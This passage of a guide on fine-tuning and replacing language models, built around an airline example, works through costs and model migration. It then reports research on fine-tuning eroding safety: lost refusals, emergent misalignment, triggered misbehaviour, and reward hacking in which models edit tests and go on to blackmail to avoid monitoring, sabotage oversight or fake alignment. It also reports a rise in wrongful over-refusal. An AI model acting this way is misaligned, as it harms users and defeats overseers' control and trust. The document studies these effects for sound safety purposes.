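To run its own small model instead, the airline needs a chip, training runs and someone to look after them. The following amounts are assumptions, which a reader can replace with real quotes:

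- one rented chip at $3 an hour, for 730 hours: $2,190
- training runs: $200
- an extra quarter of an engineer who costs $12,000 a month: $3,000

The tuned model costs $5,390 a month, about 14 times as much as the API. If F is the fixed monthly cost and a is the API's price per report, the two options cost the same at

N = F/a = 5,390/0.00375 ≈ 1.44 million reports a month

This assumes that each extra report costs nothing to run on the airline's chip until the chip is full. At 1.44 million reports a month, the chip would handle about one every two seconds, which a small model can do easily as long as the reports don't all arrive at once.

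If the airline tunes a model on a provider's servers, it doesn't need the chip, but it saves less per report. By Microsoft's figures, running a tuned model costs 0.5 to 0.7 times as much as running its base, so the airline would save at most about $188 of its $375, far less than the engineer costs. Even at 0.5 times, and with no standing fee for hosting, the airline would need about 1.7 million reports a month to break even.

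The calculation so far assumes that both models are equally accurate. Suppose a mechanic, at $60 an hour, takes five minutes to find and correct a misfiled report. Each mistake then costs $5, more than the API charges to file 1,300 reports. If the tuned model files one more report in a hundred correctly, it avoids 1,000 mistakes a month and saves $5,000, which nearly covers the extra $5,015 it costs.

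The table changes one input at a time. Both cost columns include the cost of any extra mistakes made by the less accurate model.

| Change | General model over an API | Own tuned model | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $375 | $5,390 | API, by $5,015 |
| Chip rental costs half as much | $375 | $4,295 | API, by $3,920 |
| Training is free | $375 | $5,190 | API, by $4,815 |
| Staff time falls by half | $375 | $3,890 | API, by $3,515 |
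| API price falls to $1 and $5 per million tokens | $125 | $5,390 | API, by $5,265 |
| 2 million reports a month | $7,500 | $5,390 | Tuned, by $2,110 |
| Each report takes 20,000 input and 1,000 output tokens | $7,500 | $5,390 | Tuned, by $2,110 |
| Tuned model is 3 points more accurate | $15,375 | $5,390 | Tuned, by $9,985 |
| General model is 3 points more accurate | $375 | $20,390 | API, by $20,015 |

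For this airline, the choice depends on the difference in accuracy. A lead of slightly more than one percentage point makes the tuned model cheaper, while no plausible change in the price of chips or training does. If the tuned model starts three points ahead and each new general model narrows the lead by one point, the tuned model is no longer cheaper by the second release, even before counting the cost of tuning again.

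For companies with much heavier use, token costs alone can justify training, provided that the cheaper model doesn't fail more often. Microsoft's figures imply that GPT-6.1 Sol costs about $0.77 per coding task, roughly 200 times as much as filing a report with Gemini 4 Neon. At 100,000 coding tasks a month, the bill is about $77,000, enough to pay for several engineers and many chips. This helps explain why Cursor trains its own models while many companies with smaller bills don't.

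The airline can measure the difference in accuracy before it commits to anything. It should test the untuned small model, the tuned one and the newest general model on the same unseen reports, with equal effort put into each model's prompt. A few hundred reports will reveal a large difference but not a difference of one percentage point. If exactly one of two models is right on about 8% of reports, the airline needs about 3,000 reports to measure the difference to within one point. Its archive already has that many, though its mechanics may need to check the old labels first.

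## Replacing the underlying model

When a provider retires a model, or a newer one does better in the airline's tests, the airline has to move its work to a new base model. It can reuse its labelled reports, graders, test environment and test set almost unchanged. It has to adjust its prompts and harness, and it usually has to train a new adapter.

### Why an adapter fits only one base

The correction BA in the airline's adapter has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, like the matrix W₀ it was trained for. If the matrices in the new base have 5,120 rows and columns, the sum would be

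W_new + (α/r)BA = (5,120 × 5,120) + (4,096 × 4,096)

Adding matrices means adding the numbers in matching positions, and here about 9.4 million positions in the larger matrix have no counterpart in the smaller one. The number of layers may differ too. An adapter trained on a 32-layer model has no weights for eight of the layers in a 40-layer model, and there is no rule for deciding which of the 40 correspond to the original 32.

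Matching shapes can be more dangerous, because the software may then attach the adapter without an error. Each matrix works on a list of numbers, and pretraining settles what each position in the list represents. In a toy model with only two positions, the first might show which part failed and the second which fluid leaked. An adapter with B = (1, 0)ᵀ, A = (0.5, 0) and a scale of 1 gives

BA = [0.5 0; 0 0]

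For the leaking actuator, where both positions hold 1, this adds 0.5 to the signal for the part and nothing to the signal for the fluid, which matches the house rule. If the new base stores the fluid first and the part second, the same adapter strengthens the signal for the fluid, and more leaks end up under hydraulics. Real models spread one idea over many positions, but the same problem arises because a different model spreads it differently.

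*Cross-LoRA* (2025) notes that when a provider replaces a base model, customers normally retrain their adapters or discard them. A customer that tuned all the weights and has the file can keep running the old model, but it too would normally have to retrain to get the same tuning on a new base.

### Adding old tuning to a new version

Two versions of one model family may be similar enough for the tuning to carry over. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, subtracted an old base's weights from those of its tuned version and added the difference to a new base:

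m′_new ≈ m_new + (m′_old − m_old)

For a LoRA adapter, the difference between the tuned and original weights is (α/r)BA. Adding this difference to a new base model requires no training, but the old and new models' weight matrices must have the same shapes. It also requires access to the weights, so a customer that tuned GPT-4.1 on OpenAI's servers can't do it.

In one test, researchers subtracted the weights of Meta's pretrained Llama 3.0 8B from those of its instruction-tuned version, then added the difference to the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B.

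| Test | Llama 3.1, pretrained | Llama 3.1 with the old tuning | Llama 3.0 with the old tuning | Llama 3.1 as tuned by Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 36.4 | 83.3 | 76.6 | 80.5 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 56.6 | 79.8 | 81.1 | 86.5 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 19.3 | 29.9 | 28.8 | 50.3 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 21.9 | 32.6 | 31.5 | 31.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 66.8 | 65.1 | 64.9 | 72.9 |

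The old tuning still worked, but apart from instruction following, the result scored about the same as the old tuned model. The two pretrained versions performed about equally well, and most of the improvement in maths between Meta's releases came from new tuning, which transferring the old tuning couldn't provide. A customer that moves its tuning this way may keep the benefits of its old tuning without gaining much from the new version.

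The languages test is closer to an ordinary customer's situation. Lin and colleagues tuned Llama 3.0 8B Instruct on about 15,000 examples each of Malagasy, Sinhala and Turkish, then added the resulting weight changes for each language to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, the Turkish score rose from 27.7% to 43.2%, the same as the old tuned model's, and the Malagasy score rose from 27.6% to 32.3%. The Sinhala score fell slightly, from 33.0% to 32.3%. Llama 3.1 was already better at Sinhala than the old tuned model, so adding the old tuning didn't help.

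The method failed badly when the two versions were further apart. Lin and colleagues took five snapshots of OLMo 2 7B from different points in its pretraining and tuned each on the same 220,000 maths examples. They then added the tuning from each earlier snapshot to the last one and measured the result's accuracy on GSM8K, before and after training it on those examples again.

| Tuning added to the last snapshot | Accuracy at once | Accuracy after further training |
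|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5% | 75.5% |
| From early in general pretraining | 19.6% | 78.6% |
| From the middle of general pretraining | 17.3% | 78.7% |
| From the end of general pretraining | 70.3% | 78.8% |
| From the middle of the final stage | 77.1% | 77.2% |

All five snapshots have the same shapes and come from a single training run, yet transferring tuning from the two earliest to the last removed most of its ability at maths. The researchers conclude that transfer works best between models whose weights can be blended in any proportion and still give a working model. A version number doesn't show whether two models meet that condition, so a customer has to try the transfer and test the result.

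In the last column, every transferred model ended up ahead of the one trained from scratch, even those that started at under 20%. The transferred models had been trained on the same examples twice, so the extra training may explain part of their lead. An airline that has to retrain anyway could start one run from the old tuning and another from the plain base, then keep the better model.

### Moving an adapter to a different model

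*Cross-LoRA* tries to move adapters between model families, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma, without data or training. It finds the main directions in which each model's matrices act, aligns the old model's directions with the new model's, and rewrites the adapter in terms of the new model's directions. This also handles differences in the matrices' shapes. The paper claims strong transfer between families, but aligning the directions doesn't guarantee that they have the same function in both models. *DART* (2026), a paper on video models, warns that an adapter can keep its rank and strength through such a conversion and still lose its effect.

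Other methods need preparation or some data. *GRAFT* (2026) describes two of them. LoRA-X restricts an adapter during its original training so that it will fit compatible models later, so it can't help a customer that didn't plan for this. Trans-LoRA uses the old tuned model as a teacher. It generates artificial examples from a few real ones, filters them, and trains a new adapter on the teacher's answers. *GRAFT*'s own method requires data for the new task and uses an old adapter only as the starting point for training on the new base.

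Methods that work without the original training data appeal most to customers that have lost it. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives lost data as one reason for moving adapters between image models without retraining. An airline with a good archive has little reason to risk such a transfer, since training a new adapter on a few thousand reports is cheap. *Your Fine-Tune Is a Fork You Have to Maintain*, a blog post on tianpan.co, describes the current practice as "new base model, new training run."

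### Data, graders and test environments

Each labelled report pairs text with an answer, which any model can learn from, so the archive will stay useful when the airline replaces its model. The airline should keep the raw reports as well as the training file, because the file will contain one model's prompt format. It should also record which labels came from mechanics and which from an earlier model.

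Old training tasks can be too easy for a new base model. If the old base got 60% of the reports right and the new one gets 92%, it will learn nothing from many of the old tasks in reinforcement fine-tuning, and the airline will have to collect harder ones.

Graders also need to be checked against the new model's answers. A grader that accepts only the exact answer "landing gear" will fail a model that answers "Landing gear: actuator". A better model may exploit a loophole in the grader that the old one never tried. If the grader is itself a hosted model, its provider can retire it, and the replacement's scores won't be comparable with earlier ones. The airline can guard against this by keeping a few hundred answers scored by mechanics and running every new grader on them.

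The airline can keep its training environment when it changes models if its own software runs the environment. The environment's copies of the search function and the job form don't depend on the model, though the format in which the model calls them may. Anything built inside a provider's product is less safe, because the provider can discontinue it. OpenAI, for example, scheduled its stored prompts and Agent Builder to shut down on 30 November 2026 and advised customers to move their prompts into their own code.

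### Prompts and settings

A prompt is text, so the airline can send it to any model, but the airline may have written it to correct one model's tendencies. If the old model kept leaving out the part number, an instruction added to fix that might make a new model repeat the number in every sentence.

Tuning also makes the model harder to replace. If the airline sends the tuned model's short prompt to an untuned model, the house rules are in neither the prompt nor the weights. The airline has to add them back to the prompt, which is easy if it saved the long version.

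The software around the prompt can also break. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) explains that OpenAI is due to remove GPT-5 from its API on 11 December 2026, after which any program that still requests it will get an error. Often a developer only has to change the model's name. But GPT-5's replacements don't offer its "minimal" reasoning setting, and GPT-6.1 Terra, the suggested replacement for GPT-5 mini, can call tools only through OpenAI's newer Responses API.

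Prices change as well. GPT-5 mini costs $0.25 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens, while Terra costs $1 and $5. The airline's 100,000 reports a month, with 1,000 input tokens and 50 output tokens each, would cost $125 with Terra, up from $35. They would cost $12.50 with GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model priced at $0.10 and $0.50, so the suggested replacement isn't always the one to test first.

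Recommended replacements keep changing. In August, OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5. By 13 November, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), the recommendation was GPT-6.1 Sol, and by 1 December it was GPT-6.2 Sol. A customer that began testing early may have tested a model that OpenAI later stopped recommending.

For some retired models, Google redirects requests to newer ones instead of returning an error, as it will with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash from 1 December 2026. The customer's software keeps running, but the answers, speed and cost can change. For filing repair reports, an error is arguably better, because staff will notice it within minutes, while a change in how the model files leaks could go unnoticed for months.

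### How much a score depends on the harness

In the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Harness | What carries over between requests | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that the model chooses to keep | 62.7% | $26,000 |
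| Provider Adapter | The model's hidden reasoning, with long conversations compacted | 99.9% | $19,000 |

Changing the harness while keeping the same weights cut the failures from 37.3% to 0.1% and made the run cheaper. In the Standard harness, the model had to reconstruct anything it hadn't written down, while the Provider Adapter let it continue from its earlier reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. On games the model solved in both, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.66 times as fast.

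OpenAI had seen the same effect with an older model. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one setting that keeps the model's reasoning and another that compacts long conversations. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

Many reports misused these figures by comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The Next Web made that comparison too and later pointed out the problem. A company can make the same mistake by testing a new model in a bare script against an old one in a harness that its engineers have improved for two years. It should run both models in the same harness, then give each the features its provider recommends and compare them again.

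Filing a report takes one request, so memory between requests would hardly affect it. Memory matters much more for the airline's longer job, in which a model looks up the fault history and opens a follow-up task. OpenAI returns encrypted reasoning that other companies' models can't use. If the airline builds its harness for the longer job around that feature, it may get much better results from OpenAI's models but find it harder to switch to another company's.

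### Microsoft's switch inside Copilot

Microsoft has replaced other companies' models in some of its products. In July 2026, *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models* (Wheatley, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Microsoft had switched "tens of thousands of prompts" in applications such as Excel and Outlook from other companies' models to its own MAI models. Bloomberg's source gave cost as the reason. Those prompts were a small share of the total, since Copilot handles many millions a week. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced the change for GitHub Copilot, Excel and Outlook, with Copilot Chat and PowerPoint to follow, according to *Microsoft remplace les modèles d'OpenAI et d'Anthropic*.

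This was the background to his remark that every model is substitutable. On the same earnings call, Millward reports, Nadella said that developers using MAI-Code-1-Flash in GitHub Copilot accepted more of its suggestions and that median token use fell 10%. He also claimed that a Microsoft security model, combined with Microsoft's own multi-agent harness, outperformed Anthropic's Mythos at half the cost. Given the ARC Prize result, readers need to know whether Mythos ran in the same harness to judge that comparison.

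Critics doubted that users were getting an equal replacement. The Decoder complained of weaker models at the same price and objected that Microsoft compared its models with small ones such as GPT-5.4 Mini and Anthropic's Haiku. It also quoted Microsoft's statement that its smaller model can run on older Nvidia chips, which "significantly lowers the cost of deployment for Microsoft".

Nadella and his critics can both be right. The models were substitutable in the engineering sense because the products kept working, but that doesn't show that the answers stayed as good. Acceptance rates and user feedback miss faults that nobody notices. GitHub Copilot's users could at least still choose models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

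Microsoft has since announced stronger models. MAI Code 2 is going into GitHub Copilot, and InfoCity's *Microsoft выпустил ИИ-модель MAI Code 2* (2026) describes MAI Work Flash, an office model for Excel, Word and Teams built on Code 2 Flash. Microsoft says people preferred Code 2 to GPT-6 Sol in 64% of blind comparisons on interfaces and visualisations. The new models may fix the problems criticised in July, but a company relying on Copilot in Excel could see the model change for the second time in a year, on Microsoft's schedule. If its finance team depends on Copilot for a monthly report, the company needs its own test for that report, even though it has never chosen or tuned a model.

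### OpenAI and Cursor

SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would end the contract under which Cursor offered OpenAI's models, and proposed 12 November as the last day. Until then, Cursor could keep offering the existing models but would get no new ones.

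OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. It pointed out that after Musk bought Twitter, the company broke a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. The admission concerned distillation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*.

Its contract with Cursor let OpenAI cancel within a limited period after a change of ownership. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract provided for. Its public policy of giving six months' notice applies when it retires models, not when it ends one customer's contract. Cursor had been a customer for nearly four years, and its chief executive, Michael Truell, said it had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access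 to Its AI Models*.

Cursor was unusually well prepared. Truell put OpenAI's share of Cursor's traffic at about 5%, and Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. Cursor also had its own model, Composer 2, built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Developers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in the editor with their own API keys or through Azure or Amazon Bedrock.

The cutoff didn't happen. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that on 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new cutoff date. On 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement. Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI said the agreement adds stronger protections on the use of its models and their outputs, and credited technical progress by both teams. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps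 its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) gives the announcements in full.

The companies did not publish the protections or the price, so it is hard to say what changed OpenAI's mind. Clubic relays unconfirmed guesses from TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wants more revenue before it goes public and that SpaceX wants OpenAI to rent SpaceX's data centres.

Political pressure could make Cursor retrain its own model on another base, even though nobody can switch off its copy of Kimi. UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models* relays a CNBC report from November that the company told two US House committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models.

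An airline is more likely than a coding start-up to go through a merger. Before it signs a contract for a model, it should look for a change-of-ownership clause and ask for a notice period long enough to migrate to another model.

### A migration at the airline

Suppose the airline has tuned a small model on a provider's servers, and the tuned model files 94% of reports correctly. The provider then announces that it will shut down the base model in 13 weeks. The tuned model will stop working at the same time, and the airline can't download the weights.

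In the first week, the airline searches its software for every program that calls the model, including configuration files and scheduled jobs. It also runs its test set of 3,000 reports through the old model and saves the answers, since it won't be able to do so later. (If the provider restricts the use of outputs, the airline can still keep these for comparison and leave them out of training.)

The airline next tries a newer general model, which gets 78% with the tuned model's short prompt and 91% after the airline puts the house rules back into the prompt. All these figures are invented, but restoring the rules is quite likely to produce a large gain in practice, and an airline that skipped this step would badly underestimate the new model.

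The airline could stop there, but accuracy would be three points lower than before, which would cost $15,000 a month at 100,000 reports a month and $5 per mistake. Instead it spends four weeks correcting old labels and training on the new base, which costs about $11,000 in engineer time and $200 in computing. The new tuned model is 95% accurate, which saves $20,000 a month compared with prompting alone, not counting any difference in running costs.

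A good test score alone doesn't justify switching models, so the airline sends live reports, about 69,000 of them, to both models for three weeks while the old one still does the filing. If the models disagree on 6%, mechanics would need about 350 hours to settle the more than 4,000 disagreements at five minutes each. Checking a random 500 takes about 42 hours and will show which model is usually right and whether the new one has trouble with a particular type of aircraft.

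| Weeks | Work | What happens to the airline's earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find every use of the old model and save its test answers | Keeps the archive, test set and grader |
| 2–3 | Compare new models using prompts alone | Rewrites the prompt |
| 4–7 | Correct labels, train on the new base and test again | Replaces the adapter |
| 8 | Check output format, tool calls, speed and cost | Adjusts and retests the harness |
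| 9–11 | Run both models on live reports | Rechecks the grader against mechanics' decisions |
| 12 | Switch to the new model | Keeps the old model ready as a fallback |
| 13 | Deal with delays | The old model shuts down |

Three months' notice is therefore just enough if the airline starts at once and nothing goes badly wrong. OpenAI promises three months for specialised versions of its models, and it gave no more than that for the last models that customers could fine-tune. Six months would leave time for a second round of training.

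If the airline had only Cursor's 76 days, it would have to cut the live comparison from three weeks to one. Azure customers can get as little as 60 days, according to the tianpan.co post. That would leave no time for a live comparison unless the airline shortened the training. OpenAI can retire preview models with about two weeks' notice. In that time the airline could only restore the long prompt and switch to the general model, and the extra mistakes would cost it $15,000 a month until it had trained a replacement.

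The airline can prepare for this by testing a general model with the full house rules every few months, so that it always has a fallback ready. If it had tuned an open-weight model and kept the weights, switching to a new base would take the same steps in the same order, but the airline could wait until a new base was good enough to justify the $11,000.

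## What customer training does to a model's safety

After pretraining, providers train their models to refuse harmful requests, tell the truth and stay within their instructions. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that produce these behaviors, so an airline that tunes a model to file repair reports can weaken the behaviors without meaning to.

### Refusals after harmless training

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) made the best-known early measurement in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two models on Alpaca and Dolly, public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. Before and after training, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories that providers' policies forbid. GPT-4 scored the answers, and the harmfulness rate is the share that got the worst score.

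| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Refusals weakened more for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other requests, so an average across categories can hide a bad result in one of them.

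Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), researchers took models that had refused every harmful request in the test and trained all their weights on only 100 harmless examples. The models then complied with more than 52% of the requests, even when the researchers had picked the examples that conflicted least with the safety training.

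Other results are much milder. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, cite a 2025 measurement in which harmless tuning raised harmful responses by 6.51%. The model, the data, the training method and the test all affect the figure, so an airline can't tell from a published figure how much safety its own model will lose. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, found that the losses compound when a customer tunes the same model several times, as an airline would if it trained on each quarter's reports.

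### Why harmless data has this effect

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects several explanations for why fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety. Safety training seems to act mainly on the first few tokens of an answer and to depend on a small part of the weights. It also comes after far more pretraining, and further tuning can pull the model back towards what it learned then.

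A toy example shows why the first tokens matter. Suppose that, given a harmful request, the base model opens with a refusal 95% of the time and with a direct answer 5% of the time. The examples in the airline's archive mention nothing harmful, and all of them open with a direct answer. If training on them raises the score of a direct opening by 3 relative to a refusal on every prompt, the odds of a refusal fall from 19 to 1 to about 0.95 to 1, and the model refuses the harmful request 49% of the time.

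The model may still recognise the request for what it is. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that harmless tuning suppressed refusals in models that take spoken input but left their ability to detect harmful requests intact. (Its highest figure, 87% compliance, came from harmless data that the researchers had selected for its closeness to harmful material, so it is a worst case.)

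How much the loss of refusals matters depends on how the tuned model is used. If the airline's harness accepts only the name of an aircraft system as output, a mechanic who asks for something harmful gets a label or an error. The loss becomes a real problem if the airline later puts the same model behind a chat window for passengers.

### Keeping the refusals

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes a common remedy, which is to mix safety examples (harmful requests paired with refusals) into the training data. In Qi and colleagues' tests, this worked only partly. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a harmfulness rate of 31.8%. Adding 250 safety examples reduced it to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 reduced it to 22.1%, still four times the rate before fine-tuning.

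More safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeatedly trained a Mistral model on safety examples, the rate of successful attacks fell to 51.1 points below that of the untuned model. But wrongful refusals rose by 53.4 points on a test of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Such a model might refuse to tell a mechanic how to disarm a fire-extinguisher cartridge before removing it.

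Training the tuned model to match the probabilities of an earlier version of itself, a form of distillation, gave a better balance between resisting attacks and avoiding wrongful refusals. It cut successful attacks by 5.4 points and raised wrongful refusals by only 5.1 points. Customers can rarely do this with a hosted model.

There is little direct evidence on whether a model loses fewer of its refusals under reinforcement fine-tuning with a sound grader than under supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement fine-tuning causes less forgetting of other skills, which is a reason to expect that it also preserves refusals better, but not proof. An airline that chooses it should still run the safety tests.

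### Bad answers in one field, bad behaviour in others

A model that has lost its refusals does harm when someone asks for it, but *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) reported a model that volunteered harmful answers to innocent questions. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the 2025 team tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. The tuned model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

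Two control datasets narrowed down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user wanted flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither produced broad misbehaviour in the original tests. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause it, and the bad intent implied by the answers seemed to matter.

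The headline figure can mislead because it comes from selected questions. Schreiber and Goldstein report that the tuned model misbehaved in about 20% of answers to eight questions the researchers picked afterwards as interesting, and in 6% of answers to the 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

OpenAI reproduced the effect and extended it beyond code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated good and bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set. All the bad sets caused misbehaviour in other areas, while the good sets didn't. One copy, trained on incorrect car-maintenance advice, suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when a user needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than absurd advice, so a customer who only skims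 the training data could miss the more harmful examples.

Smaller models are less prone to this. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure and secure code, twice each, and found a consistent difference in only two, both with more than 200 billion weights. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fits that pattern, reporting that alignment fell after insecure-code training in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models with 235 and 397 billion weights. But all 12 of Schreiber and Goldstein's models got worse after training on reckless medical advice, so using a small model gives only limited protection.

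Wang and colleagues offer the most developed explanation. They compared GPT-4o before and after tuning with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal numerical values into features that people can try to interpret. One feature, which they link to a "toxic persona", was more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour in the tuned models. On this account, the model learned during pretraining what a malicious character sounds like, and training on bad answers in one field strengthens that character everywhere because that is an easy way to make those answers more likely.

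Reinforcement learning can also make a model misaligned. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, and the model became more misaligned as training went on. A version of o3-mini without earlier safety training became substantially more misaligned than the normal one. In supervised fine-tuning of GPT-4o, however, earlier safety training made no clear difference. The researchers suspect that a model's starting behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own attempts.

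### Could an airline do this by accident?

An ordinary customer would have to train on answers that are consistently wrong or harmful. A software company might do this by tuning a coding model on years of its own code without removing the vulnerabilities. An airline might do it by training a model to write repair advice from a manual the manufacturer had withdrawn as unsafe.

Scattered mistakes in the training data are less worrying. Wang and colleagues found that the effect depended on the share of incorrect data. When they trained on human-written text, broad misalignment appeared only if the tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. A wrong label on a repair report is probably much less likely than a page of dangerous advice to make a model take on a malicious character.

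Cleaning the data is the obvious remedy, and the alternatives look weaker on closer inspection. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training early. In five of their seven affected runs on code, a version saved during training had at least 90% of the new skill and no measurable misalignment. OpenAI's service gave them no intermediate versions of GPT-4o, but a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of its misalignment.

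But the skill those models kept was writing insecure code. A company that trained on bad code by accident wants its model to lose that skill, so early stopping would leave most of the problem in place. Early stopping also failed with the medical advice, where misalignment appeared too early to separate from learning the task. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules and found no runs that were clearly better aligned and had learned the task equally well.

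A little further training on good examples seemed to repair misaligned models. Wang and colleagues reported that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. Mixing in good data from the start also seems to help. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), five of six models trained on bad advice mixed with ordinary chat data showed negligible misalignment, while the sixth was misaligned 18% of the time.

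Dubiński and colleagues showed how both repairs can be misleading. They trained models on insecure code mixed with helpful, harmless conversations and asked them the usual test questions, such as how to make a quick buck. They then repeated the questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which made the prompt look like the training data.

| Training of GPT-4o | Misaligned answers, usual questions | Same questions, Python format |
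|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% good conversations | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% good conversations | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | Near zero | 0.41% |

The good data had taught the model to behave well only in some contexts. With the second method, the model rarely gave misaligned answers, but it still gave them about ten times as often with the Python format as without it. The trigger can be an ordinary topic. After training on recipes, 20% of which were for poisonous fish dishes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

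One of Betley and colleagues' controls that had seemed clean was also affected. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code "for teaching" misbehaved in 7.1% of answers when the test question also mentioned preparing a class, while GPT-4o with the same training rarely did.

### When a model learns to cheat its grader

A grader that rewards cheating can teach a model bad behaviour even if the customer supplies no bad examples. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained models by reinforcement learning in coding environments with known loopholes. The models learned to exploit the loopholes and then misbehaved in other ways, including by sabotaging safety research, cooperating with malicious users and faking good behaviour.

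Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, rebuilt the experiment with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They took 103 coding problems and changed the tests so that a correct program would fail. The prompt hinted at ways around the tests, such as ending the program before any test ran. As a control, they trained the same model in an environment patched to block those tricks.

By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat were cheating almost every time. Jose and Stastny then put the models into unrelated scenarios. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system that would monitor it. In another, to expand its own trading programme, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Misalignment rose as models learned to cheat, but not in the runs where they never did.

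One remedy, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that cheating is allowed. The model still cheats, but because it is now following instructions, training is less likely to reinforce a dishonest character. MacDiarmid and colleagues found this the most reliable of the remedies they tried. In Jose and Stastny's runs, it reduced misalignment to about the level of models that had never cheated. Another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit.

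An inoculation prompt can also become a trigger for misaligned behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to lie about trivia under such a prompt, then asked it unrelated questions with the same prompt present. The model gave misaligned answers to 11.6% of these questions when it had been trained on answers it generated itself, as in reinforcement learning, and to 21.6% when it had been trained on a different model's answers.

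Jose and Stastny also tried to prepare the model for reinforcement learning by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find faults in tests. The model agreed with this view when questioned and kept to it when challenged. But after reinforcement learning, it was more misaligned than the models without this preparation, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 against their 0.25 to 0.36. A model's statements about its values therefore seem to be poor evidence of how later training will change it.

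The airline would have this problem only if it used reinforcement learning, left a loophole in the grader and kept training after the model had found it. For example, if it trained a model on the longer maintenance job and the grader checked only that a follow-up record existed, the model could learn to create empty records. Whether it would then misbehave more widely is uncertain, because the experiments made cheating unusually easy and honest success impossible. In Wang and colleagues' test on real coding tasks, models that cheated didn't become broadly misaligned, but they did become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, which would be a serious problem in a model that opens and closes maintenance jobs.

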